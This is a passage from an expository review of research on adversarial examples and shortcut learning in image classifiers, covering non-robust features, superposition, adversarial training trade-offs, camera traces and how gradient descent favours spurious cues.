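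Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time, but a new network trained on them learned nothing about the true classes. It learned the visible rule instead, labelling cats as "deer". Under the standard attack with a per-pixel limit, the new network learned something about the true classes, but its predictions matched the visible rule more often (40.4%) than the true labels (23.7%). In the original experiment, predictions matched the true labels more often (43.7% against 16.2%), so whether a network learns non-robust features more than visible ones depends on the attack.

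Nakkiran also built a task whose data contain no fragile pattern. Every image is all black or all white, with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image, although the network had been robust after one pass through the data. Nakkiran's explanation is that the network first learned the right boundary and then had to become extremely sensitive to fit the wrong labels.

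Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples exploit useful features, so removing every fault would not end adversarial vulnerability. They had not meant that all adversarial examples do so, or that the dataset alone causes the vulnerability. They also argued that Nakkiran's perturbations are further evidence of a link between transfer and learning.

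The definition of a non-robust feature also cannot settle on its own whether fragility comes from the data or from the network, because it depends on how a function behaves on altered images, which are not part of the data. Nakkiran notes that for any robust feature, another function agrees with it on all the data but can be reversed by a tiny change to the pixels. This second function counts as a useful, non-robust feature, so by this definition every dataset contains such features.

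### How often does an attack exploit a fault?

Nakkiran had to search for faults deliberately, which leaves open how often ordinary attacks use them. Crawford and colleagues measured this by showing each image, before and after an attack on one network, to four other networks that differed from it only in their random seed. If $\tilde f$ is the average output of the four, their measure is

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{src})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho}.$$

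The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The denominator $\rho$ is the average distance between ordinary images of the original class and those of the target class. A value near 1 means that the four networks' outputs change about as much as if the image had changed class. A value near 0 means that their outputs hardly change, so the attack exploited something specific to the network it was made for.

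The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with a value below 0.10. A dash means there is no figure for that combination.

| Limit per pixel | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
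| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

With ordinary training, most of the successful attacks that changed each pixel by at most one brightness step exploited faults, but almost none did when the limit was eight steps. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a fault often takes a smaller change than exploiting a data feature, and that an attack guided by the network's gradients switches to data features once larger changes are allowed. Attacks limited to one brightness step also failed often, leaving the ordinary network with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 3.7% when the limit was three steps.

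The middle column supports treating faults and data features as separate weaknesses. Sharpness-aware training looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. It reduced the share of faults and raised accuracy under the weakest attack to 79.1%. But the average length of the change needed to alter the data features stayed at 0.38, the same as with ordinary training, while adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

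Faults are also easier to disrupt. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured their adversarial images, as they had the training images. Images from the standard attack kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time, while images made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

All five networks share an architecture and a training procedure. If that procedure produced the same weakness every time, the measure would wrongly count it as a data feature. Crawford and colleagues expect faults and data features to lie on a continuous scale, which makes any cut-off somewhat arbitrary.

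### Are the features useful under other training objectives?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared ordinary classifiers, which learn from labels, with networks that learn from unlabelled images in three ways. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give two altered versions of the same picture similar activations. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. All three methods produce good features when trained on ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues reasoned that a truly useful feature should help under all of these objectives.

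Like Ilyas and colleagues, they built one training set from the features of a robust classifier and another from those of an ordinary classifier. They trained a network on each set with each of the four objectives, fitted a linear probe to its activations, and measured the probe's accuracy on ordinary test images. They divided that accuracy by the accuracy obtained when training on ordinary images with the same objective, and took the lowest of the four ratios as the overall score. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134.

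Attacks showed the same division. Adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

The design of the test may account for part of the gap. The non-robust images look like the randomly chosen photographs they started from, and only a faint change links them to their labels. Training without labels does little to make a network encode that change instead of the visible object. The robust images avoid this problem because their visible content changes to match the label. But the starting photographs cannot explain everything. Li and colleagues also built images from pure noise, using the non-robust features of a contrastive network. Contrastive learning on these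 images reached 60.0% accuracy, while supervised learning reached only 18.7%.

The low scores show that how a network learns affects which non-robust features it can use, but not that the features fail to predict labels in photographs. Li and colleagues set a stricter standard for usefulness than Ilyas and colleagues, who call a feature useful if it correlates with the label. A pattern can correlate with the label even if it doesn't help a network fill in a hidden patch.

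### Why a "robust" dataset falls short

Li and colleagues also questioned the claim that robust features in the training images can make a network robust. They trained classifiers in the ordinary way on a "robust" version of CIFAR-10, then tested them with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks that is harder to evade. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255, accuracy was about 12%, and it was close to zero with contrastive training. They took this as a sign that vulnerability does not come from the data alone.

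Crawford and colleagues found the same gap. Under an attack of up to 8/255 per pixel, an adversarially trained network had 61.6% accuracy, while a network trained normally on the robust dataset had 2.0%. Fewer than 10% of the successful attacks fell below the 0.10 cut-off, so most of them exploited features that the other networks had learned too. If robust data protected a network only against attacks on data features, faults should have accounted for the difference.

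Crawford and colleagues suggest that the network learned non-robust features again from the supposedly robust images. To test this, they used its activations to build another dataset by the same method. The new images mostly looked like their starting photographs, as they do when the method uses an ordinary network. They cite earlier evidence that a robust feature can consist of many useful non-robust ones, so an image that contains the robust feature also contains the non-robust ones. Nothing in ordinary training favors combining them in the robust way. This weakens Li and colleagues' suggestion that robust features are not enough for robustness, because the new network was not using robust features. It also means that the same images can produce a robust or a fragile network, depending on how the network processes them.

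### Superposition

Superposition is a proposed explanation of where in a network the fragility comes from. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has neurons. It gives each feature a direction in the space of activations, and because there are more directions than dimensions, they cannot all be perpendicular. If feature $i$ has value $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, reading off feature $j$ gives

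$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i),$$

where $h$ is the layer's activation. The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small, since most features are absent from most images.

Suppose that 80 neurons store 401 features, each as a direction. Even in the best arrangement, a typical pair of directions overlaps by about 0.1. If one unrelated feature has the value 1, it adds about 0.1 to the reading for "dog", which the network can ignore with a threshold of 0.3. An attacker can change each of the 400 other features by only 0.02, up or down, so that every overlap pushes the reading the same way. Together these changes add $400 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.8$ to the reading. Their combined length is $0.02 \times \sqrt{400} = 0.4$, and a change of that length in the dog feature alone would add only 0.4. With 401 neurons, the directions could be perpendicular,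 and changing the other features would add nothing.

The small shifts add up, as they did with the 100 weak cues. But those cues all predicted the label, while the 400 features here may have nothing to do with dogs.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, using small networks trained to reconstruct 100 features from 20 neurons. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so the effect also ran in the other direction. Changing how rare the features are also changes the data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this would, if anything, hide superposition's effect on vulnerability.

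Stevinson and colleagues studied a simple classification task in which they could calculate the best attack. To move an input from class $j$ to class $k$, the attack changes the input in proportion to $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$, where $W_e$ maps inputs to the layer and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. This usually changes the evidence for other classes too, because their directions overlap with these two. A standard attack found perturbations close to the calculated ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the layer had as many neurons as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

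In the same experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, networks with different random seeds arranged their directions differently when the inputs were independent of one another, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. An attack can therefore transfer because networks compress the same data in the same way, even if the perturbation contains no real evidence for the new class. Under the measure used by Crawford and colleagues, such an attack would count as one on data features.

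Evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted interference and the actual effect of attacks on uninvolved classes was 0.89 with two neurons in that layer and 0.16 with ten. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that robustness to attack nevertheless stayed low and roughly flat across the widths. Interference in the final layer therefore cannot fully explain the low robustness, although earlier layers may contribute.

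Researchers cannot yet count the features in a large network directly, so they use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activations with a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Gorton and Lewis found that these descriptions were more accurate for more robust versions of ResNet-18, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features from how evenly the total activity is spread across the dictionary entries. Adversarial training increased this estimate up to twofold on two-class tasks but cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the estimate fell in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the deep ones. These mixed results contradict the simple prediction that networks always become robust by reducing superposition.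 Both papers' results depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the network's features, so neither is conclusive.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition to non-robust features in the same kind of small network that Gorton and Lewis used. The data contained 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested, so the network had fewer features to store. Ordinary training kept all 100 at two of those levels. The network was trained to reconstruct its inputs without labels, so "non-robust" here means only that a feature is weak enough for an attack to swamp.

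### Which claims can be true together

Three small examples show that predictive but fragile patterns, overfitting and superposition can each cause adversarial examples, so none of them is the only cause. In the example with 100 weak cues, a linear classifier gives every cue its own weight, so it has no superposition, yet a small shift in the cues reverses its answer. The network trained on black and white squares became fragile by fitting wrong labels, although its data had no fragile pattern. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, the network was vulnerable because it had too few neurons, and the vulnerability disappeared once it had enough.

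Ilyas and colleagues claim that some perturbations contain useful features, which is compatible with Nakkiran's result that others do not. Their claim conflicts with the view that all adversarial examples are faults, but that view cannot explain why networks learn the true classes from fixed-target images. Li and colleagues do not contradict Ilyas and colleagues, because the two papers use "useful" in different senses.

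Superposition is harder to assign to either the data or the network. A reading for "dog" that includes interference predicts the label on ordinary images and fails under attack, so it meets the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature even though the interference comes from the network. If an attack changed only that interference, a network trained on fixed-target images should learn the visible rule and give ordinary photographs the shifted labels. But in the original experiment, its answers matched the true labels far more often than the shifted ones. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the interfering features are also useful, which could explain the result, but they did not test this. It therefore remains unproven that superposition is the main cause in large image classifiers, and Shi and colleagues also consider it unresolved how common the mechanism is in deep networks.

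Arguably, the correlation between a faint pattern and a label belongs to the photographs, while the network's architecture and training determine whether it uses the pattern and how easily an attacker can reverse it.

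## Do non-robust features cause errors on ordinary images?

Most images that a classifier sees have not been altered to fool it. A pattern that fails under a computed perturbation might still work well on every unaltered photograph, so the experiments described so far don't show whether non-robust features cause errors on ordinary images.

Two contributors to the 2019 Distill discussion gave a reason to think that non-robust features cause errors on ordinary images. They described adversarial examples as a special case of failure under distribution shift. They argued that networks depend on superficial statistics of the training images, and that an attack is the most damaging change to those statistics that can be found. They cited networks that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes using only the finest detail of each image, which looks plain grey to people. Blur or sensor noise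 could also disturb such detail and cause errors in a network that depends on it. They also warned that adversarial training protects against changes to fine and medium detail but can make networks worse at handling coarse changes. On images with simulated fog, it lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. They concluded that researchers should test against a much wider range of changes. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and expected such tests to reveal more non-robust features.

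The features behind adversarial examples don't necessarily cause natural failures, even if every adversarial example is a failure under distribution shift. They cause natural errors only when a natural change pushes many weak cues the same way. In the example with 100 weak cues, an attacker defeated their average by moving every cue by 0.6 against the label. If sensor noise instead moves each cue by 0.6 up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel. The average typically moves by only 0.06, and accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 99.5%. But if a new camera raises every cue by 0.6, the classifier predicts "positive" almost every time, and its accuracy falls to about 50% when the classes are balanced.

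### Corrupted medical images

Mouton and colleagues tested this on five sets of small medical images. They repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets, allowing changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. Networks trained on the resulting images should have had only non-robust features to learn from. With every class weighted equally, their accuracy was 59.24% on tissue slides (PathMNIST), where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), where guessing would give 50%.

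They also trained networks adversarially, by minimising

$$\ell(y, f(x)) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta^\star)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second, weighted by $\beta = 5$, measures how much the class probabilities change under the attack $\delta^\star$. Finally, they tested all the networks on the original test images and on versions with altered contrast, noise, blur, JPEG compression and other corruptions. The table shows two of the five datasets. OctMNIST contains retinal scans.

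| Dataset and test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, clean | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST, clean | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Across the five datasets, adversarially trained networks were 2 to 12 points less accurate than standard networks on clean images. On corrupted images, they were 8 to 33 points more accurate on most datasets. Mouton and colleagues attribute the standard networks' lower accuracy on corrupted images to their reliance on non-robust features. As evidence, they note that networks trained only on such features mostly lost accuracy in the same way.

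The chest X-rays were an exception. Adversarial training did not give the best result on the corrupted X-rays. The network trained only on non-robust features still did well on them, even though attacks reduced its accuracy to almost zero. An attacker could reverse those features, but the corruptions did not, just as random noise did not reverse the weak cues.

The results on the other datasets also have more than one explanation. Noise and JPEG compression are pixel changes, so adversarial training could help with them directly, whichever features the network uses. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that training on similarly altered images might narrow the gap. They used images of only 32 by 32 pixels and one convolutional architecture. The corruptions were also artificial, and images from another hospital would be a more realistic test.

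### Photographs that only the robust network gets right

*Natural Jammers* looked for harmful non-robust features in unaltered photographs by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network right | 33,071 | 5,002 |
| Ordinary network wrong | 2,140 | 9,787 |

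The 2,140 images that only the robust network classified correctly make up 4.3% of the total. Across 17 robust networks, each compared with an ordinary network of the same architecture, the share ranged from 3.1% to 5.3%. The researchers call these images "jammed" because they think fine detail in them misleads the ordinary network.

To test this, they filtered out the fine detail, and the ordinary network's accuracy on the jammed images rose from 0% to 31.8%. With a somewhat stronger filter, its accuracy on the 5,002 images that only it had classified correctly fell from 100% to 23.7%.

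These changes in accuracy are weaker evidence than they seem. Accuracy on the jammed images starts at zero because the researchers selected images that the ordinary network gets wrong, so changing the images can only raise it. Accuracy on the other group starts at 100% and can only fall. If many of the network's answers were close calls, almost any small change would produce both effects. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 of the 2,140 images out of the jammed group and 873 new ones in. The researchers take this as a sign that jamming moves from image to image without going away, but close calls would produce the same result. The ordinary network was also less confident on the jammed images (0.52 on average) than on the images that it alone got right (0.66).

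But chance alone can't explain the recovery, because a new answer picked at random from 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. So for nearly a third of the jammed images (about 680, or 6% of the ordinary network's errors), the network had evidence for the right class, but fine detail outweighed it. The same filter also lowered accuracy to 85.1% on the images that both networks had classified correctly. That lost about 4,900 right answers, so fine detail helps this network far more often than it hurts.

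The researchers also combined the fine detail of a jammed image with the coarse content of an image that both networks got right. The ordinary network gave these hybrids the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. When they recombined the two parts of a jammed image, the wrong label returned 99.9% of the time. They conclude that fine detail misleads the network only when it matches the coarse structure of its own image. But the hybrids would also have kept their correct labels if fine detail had no misleading effect. Recombining an image's own parts restores the original, so this control only confirms that the procedure works.

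The grafting result also gives a reason to doubt that the jamming patterns are the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. In the relabelling experiment, a new network could learn from the perturbations only because similar patterns indicated the same class in many images. Each jamming pattern seems to work in only one image.

Other controls in the paper rule out some trivial explanations. Zooming in also raised accuracy on the jammed images with all six resizing methods tested, and the recovery still appeared when the researchers painted over the border instead of cropping it. But the paper lacks the most important control, a comparison between two ordinary networks. Networks that differ only in their random seed also disagree on some images. If filtering corrected the answers on a third of the images that one ordinary network gets wrong and another gets right, the recovery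 on the jammed images would not be specific to non-robust features. It would also help to have a result for the 9,787 images that both networks got wrong, which the paper does not report.

Which images are jammed depends mostly on the network. The jammed groups of two different architectures typically overlapped by less than 0.15 (the number of images in both groups divided by the number in either). Two random groups of this size would overlap by about 0.02. Some photographs are therefore more prone to this error than others, but most are not jammed for every network.

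### Traces of the camera

Better evidence that invisible patterns can change a model's answers comes from the faint marks that cameras and image software leave in every photograph. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Linear probes on these numbers could recover how an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized. For models trained to match images with captions, accuracy on these three properties could exceed 80%. Even with the central 95% of the picture hidden, probes on all of these caption-trained models identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

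A network can record such a trace without using it, so Ramos and colleagues also measured its effect on predictions. They labelled each test image by finding the most similar training images. In one arrangement, only training images of the correct class had the same JPEG compression as the test image. In another, only those of the wrong classes did. Accuracy differed markedly between the two arrangements for some models, especially those trained with captions. When the compression settings were random, however, accuracy was only slightly lower than when all images had the same setting. The trace therefore reduces accuracy mainly when it is correlated with the class.

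The researchers found a similar effect in photographs without any added processing. They photographed 730 objects or scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one picture, an encoder had to find its partner among many others. Some encoders did this almost perfectly when the other pictures came from the partner's type of camera, but the success rate could drop below 85% when they came from the same type of camera as the given picture. The encoder sometimes ranked a different scene from the same type of camera above the same scene from the other type. No attacker was involved, although the researchers chose the competing pictures to make the effect visible.

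Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, explain these traces as ordinary shortcut learning. In web photographs, for example, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, so a mark left by the lens can help predict the subject. To test this, the researchers recompressed ImageNet, giving each image a JPEG setting specific to its class with a chosen probability, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. As the probability rose, the networks did better on test images compressed in the same way, but once the correlation was strong they did worse on ordinary test images. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and camera make, although the researchers had manipulated only the compression.

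Stojnić and colleagues then selected three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs that differed in how strongly camera settings correlated with subject. Models trained on the set with the strongest correlation were the most easily distracted by camera type. All three sets consisted of existing web photographs, so this result links the effect to correlations that occur without manipulation.

The effect appears small for an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Stojnić and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on computer-generated images and found it about as sensitive to compression and resizing settings as one trained on ImageNet. Its accuracy differed by 2.0 points between the most and least favourable arrangements of compression settings, and by 6.1 points for resizing. Training with blurred, recoloured and grey images reduced this sensitivity and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on black-and-white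 sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Training on grey images could itself help with sketches, so the gain may not necessarily come from removing camera traces.

These traces are shortcuts that people can't see. They are probably also non-robust features, since saving a file at a different quality changes its pixels only slightly, but neither paper tests whether an attack within a fixed budget can reverse them. Their harm also depends on a change in how they correlate with the classes, as it does for backgrounds in Waterbirds.

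### What adversarial training gains and costs

If non-robust features caused most natural errors, adversarial training should reduce those errors in general. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compares ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same architectures. Under strong attacks that changed each pixel by up to 4/255, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 34.1% accuracy, ViT-B (a transformer) 49.7%, and ConvNeXt-L (a large modern convolutional network) 60.1%. The table shows scores without an attack, with the ordinary network's score first in each cell and the adversarially trained network's second.

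| Test images | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-L | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet photographs | 75.9 → 66.1 | 84.3 → 78.1 | 75.8 → 73.4 |
| Household objects (ObjectNet) | 17.9 → 9.1 | 27.1 → 17.7 | 13.2 → 12.7 |
| Difficult viewpoints | 12.5 → 7.5 | 22.0 → 12.8 | 13.3 → 9.4 |
| Noise, blur, weather and similar | 23.3 → 15.3 | 55.4 → 40.7 | 34.3 → 36.6 |
| Art and cartoons | 35.4 → 40.3 | 53.5 → 59.4 | 32.8 → 50.7 |
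| Black-and-white sketches | 23.0 → 21.8 | 40.1 → 45.1 | 23.7 → 35.7 |

Scores are accuracies in percent, except those for noise, blur and weather, which measure error relative to AlexNet. Higher scores are better. Adversarial training mostly helped when an image kept an object's shape but changed its style, which fits the idea that adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine texture. It did not help with new viewpoints or household scenes. ViT-B gained the most, possibly because the perturbed images served as extra training data for an architecture that needs a lot of it. Another ViT-B, trained first on a larger set of photographs, beat the adversarially trained one on all six tests.

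Mouton and colleagues found large gains on most corrupted medical datasets, but ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-L both did worse on ImageNet photographs corrupted with noise, blur and weather effects, so the medical finding doesn't hold for corrupted images in general. Image size, the mix of corruptions and the rest of the training recipe could all contribute to the difference.

Adversarially trained models do worse on natural photographs partly because they are less accurate overall. Moayeri and colleagues corrected for this by dividing accuracy on each new test set by accuracy on ImageNet. Adversarial training left this ratio about the same for corrupted images but lowered it for photographs of household objects. They attribute the difference to backgrounds, because corruptions leave the usual background in place while the household photographs change it, along with rotation and viewpoint.

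They tested backgrounds more directly by pasting objects onto backgrounds from their own class or from a random class. The random backgrounds reduced accuracy more for nine of the ten networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks than for ordinary networks, but this was true for only five of the ten trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. For one ResNet-50 trained with a large $\ell_2$ budget, the relative loss in accuracy was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version. This matches their results on Waterbirds.

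Adversarial training does reduce one kind of natural error. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models, including on neighbouring video frames that people can barely tell apart. The video test counts a network's worst answer among these frames, so it resembles an attack limited to a few natural changes. On two video datasets, adversarially trained networks scored 6.7 and 4.9 points higher than their accuracy on single frames would predict, so some errors on unaltered video come from sensitivity to tiny changes. But because these networks were less accurate to begin with, the ResNet-50 versions still scored 8.5 and 0.7 points below the networks without adversarial training. On most other natural shifts, Taori and colleagues found little or no benefit from robustness to artificial changes.

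The loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training depends on the size of the perturbations used. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports results for a 100-class version of ImageNet. A ResNet-50 scored 79.0% with ordinary training and 79.3% after training against perturbations of length up to 0.25, while its accuracy under attacks of that size rose from 45.9% to 73.6%. With a limit of 3 during training, ordinary accuracy fell to 69.9%. Training against small perturbations can therefore give useful protection with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, although another architecture, VGG-16, lost 2.5 percentage points even at 0.25.

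The kind of image change used in training can matter more than the maximum size of the change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that networks trained against learned imitations of natural variation, such as snow, beat adversarially robust classifiers by as much as 20 to 30 points in difficult natural conditions. This supports the argument from the Distill discussion that resistance to tiny pixel changes is too narrow a goal.

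Researchers also hoped that adversarial training would make networks see more like people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, cite some evidence for this. When images were designed to make an ordinary and a robust network disagree, people tended to agree with the robust one. Images designed to change the internal activity of robust networks also affected human judgements and neurons in monkeys.

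Reznik and colleagues then compared four robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, for example about whether a picture showed a lion or a golden retriever, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%). The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with a given person on each picture, so the result shows only that no classifier did clearly better than the others.

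Seventeen other robust models give a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These models use some of the same information as people to recognise objects, but training them to resist small pixel changes did not make their category boundaries match people's.

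## Why does training favour an easy cue over the intended concept?

In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label in every image, while the background agrees with the label in only 95% of the training images. A network that relies on the background is using the less reliable cue, even though training rewards only low error. This happens because of how gradient descent, the standard training procedure, lowers the error. It starts from small weights and repeatedly shifts each one in proportion to how quickly the shift reduces the loss. Some features reduce the loss faster than others for reasons largely unrelated to how well they predict the label.

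### A model with two weights

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, already shows the effect. Let the label $y$ be −1 or +1. The core feature $x_1$ equals the label, and the shortcut $x_2$ equals five times the label. The model's score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its answer is the sign of the score. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the score multiplied by the label. Gradient descent then changes the weights at the rates

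$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = g, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = 5g, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The number $g$ scales how much an image changes the weights. It starts at 0.5 and approaches zero as the model becomes confident in the right answer. Both weights start at zero, so $w_2$ is always five times $w_1$. The shortcut's value is also five times as large, so it contributes 25 times as much to the score.

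With $w_1 = 0.2$ and $w_2 = 1$, a positive image scores 0.2 + 5 = 5.2, which gives 99.5% confidence. If the shortcut reverses, the score becomes 0.2 − 5 = −4.8, and the model gives the wrong answer with 99.2% confidence, even though the core feature predicts the label perfectly. More training doesn't help, because every image changes the two weights in the same ratio.

Now suppose that the shortcut agrees with the label in only 95% of the images and has the opposite sign in the rest, the exceptions. At first all images pull equally hard, so the shortcut's contribution grows 25 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 22.5 times as fast as the core feature's. Following the averaged equations further gives these approximate values:

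| Training time (steps × step size) | Core contribution | Shortcut contribution | Answer on exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 1.3 | wrong |
| 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.6 | wrong |
| 24 | 1.8 | 1.8 | about to become right |
| Very long | keeps growing | 1.5 | right |

For most of this period the model classifies 95% of images correctly, although the core feature alone would give 100%. The remaining 5% eventually correct the model, because their gradients raise the core weight, lower the shortcut weight, and stay large while the model gets those images wrong. Once it classifies every image correctly, the gradients from all images shrink and the correction slows down. Making the core feature's contribution ten times the shortcut's takes tens of thousands of times as long as making it three times the shortcut's.

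Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, call this slow correction a statistical skew. They prove for a wider class of linear problems that the shortcut's share shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, and more slowly the stronger its correlation with the label. To look for the effect in neural networks, they took images with an added shortcut that was uncorrelated with the label, then duplicated those in which the shortcut agreed with the label until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplication added no new images, so the dataset was no harder to fit perfectly. Networks trained on the duplicated set still relied more on the shortcut, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 alike.

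### How memorisation stops the correction

The two-weight model must use the core feature to fit the exceptions, but a model with more inputs can memorise them instead.

When a linear model can fit all its training data, gradient descent on this loss gradually approaches the direction of the max-margin solution, which has the smallest total squared weight that gives every image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Suppose there are 1,000 training images, 50 of them exceptions, and each image also contains 3,000 pixels of random detail with variance 1. Using only the core feature requires $w_1 = 1$, for a total squared weight of 1. Setting $w_2 = 0.2$ instead gives ordinary images a score of 1 and exceptions a score of −1. Each exception then needs another 2 points, which can come from small weights that match that image's random detail. These weights add 4/3,000 per exception to the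 total squared weight, or about 0.07 for all 50. With 0.04 for the shortcut, the total is about 0.11, a ninth of the total for the core feature. This calculation ignores chance overlaps between the images' random details, but it shows why training can favour the shortcut even when the core feature is perfectly predictive. The memorised details don't help with a new exception, so its score stays near −1.

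In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. One input was a shortcut, equal to ten times the label in 90% of the examples, and 298 others were pure noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but it scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut held in only 10% of cases. Even 50,000 passes through the data did not fix this. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so this kind of memorisation does not require an enormous network.

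In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) ran the missing control by training the same linear model with and without noise specific to each example. Their shortcut also held in 90% of cases. Without the noise, the model first used the shortcut and then switched to the core feature. When the noise was present, it memorised the exceptions and kept using the shortcut.

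Larger networks can memorise more training images, so training may do less to correct their reliance on a shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task was to recognise blond hair and few of the men are blond. They weighted the loss so that every group, meaning each combination of label and shortcut, counted equally. On CelebA, the smallest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group, while networks large enough to fit every training image had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and the best large one 42.4%. Average error fell as the networks grew.

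Without the weighting, both small and large models did badly on the worst group, so model size seems to matter mainly when the training objective already gives the exceptions extra weight. In simulations, the harm from size disappeared when the researchers balanced the groups or removed the shortcut. They propose that large models tend to learn whichever solution requires memorising the fewest examples. Relying on the shortcut in the simulations meant memorising only the few exceptions, whereas relying on the core feature, which was noisy, would have meant memorising many ordinary examples.

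This pattern matches the behaviour of the ResNet-50 that fitted all its training images of waterbirds on land but often failed on new ones. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons critical for such memorisation.

Nagarajan and colleagues found that random noise isn't necessary either. They call their second cause a geometric skew. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the weights needed to separate the classes by core features alone grow with the number of training images, perhaps because a larger set contains more difficult pictures. Fitting a few exceptions with core features is therefore much cheaper than fitting the whole set that way. The max-margin solution saves weight by using the shortcut for the ordinary images and the core features mostly for the exceptions. For a shortcut with values of ±1, Nagarajan and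 colleagues prove roughly that its weight satisfies

$$w_{\text{shortcut}} \ge 1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}},$$

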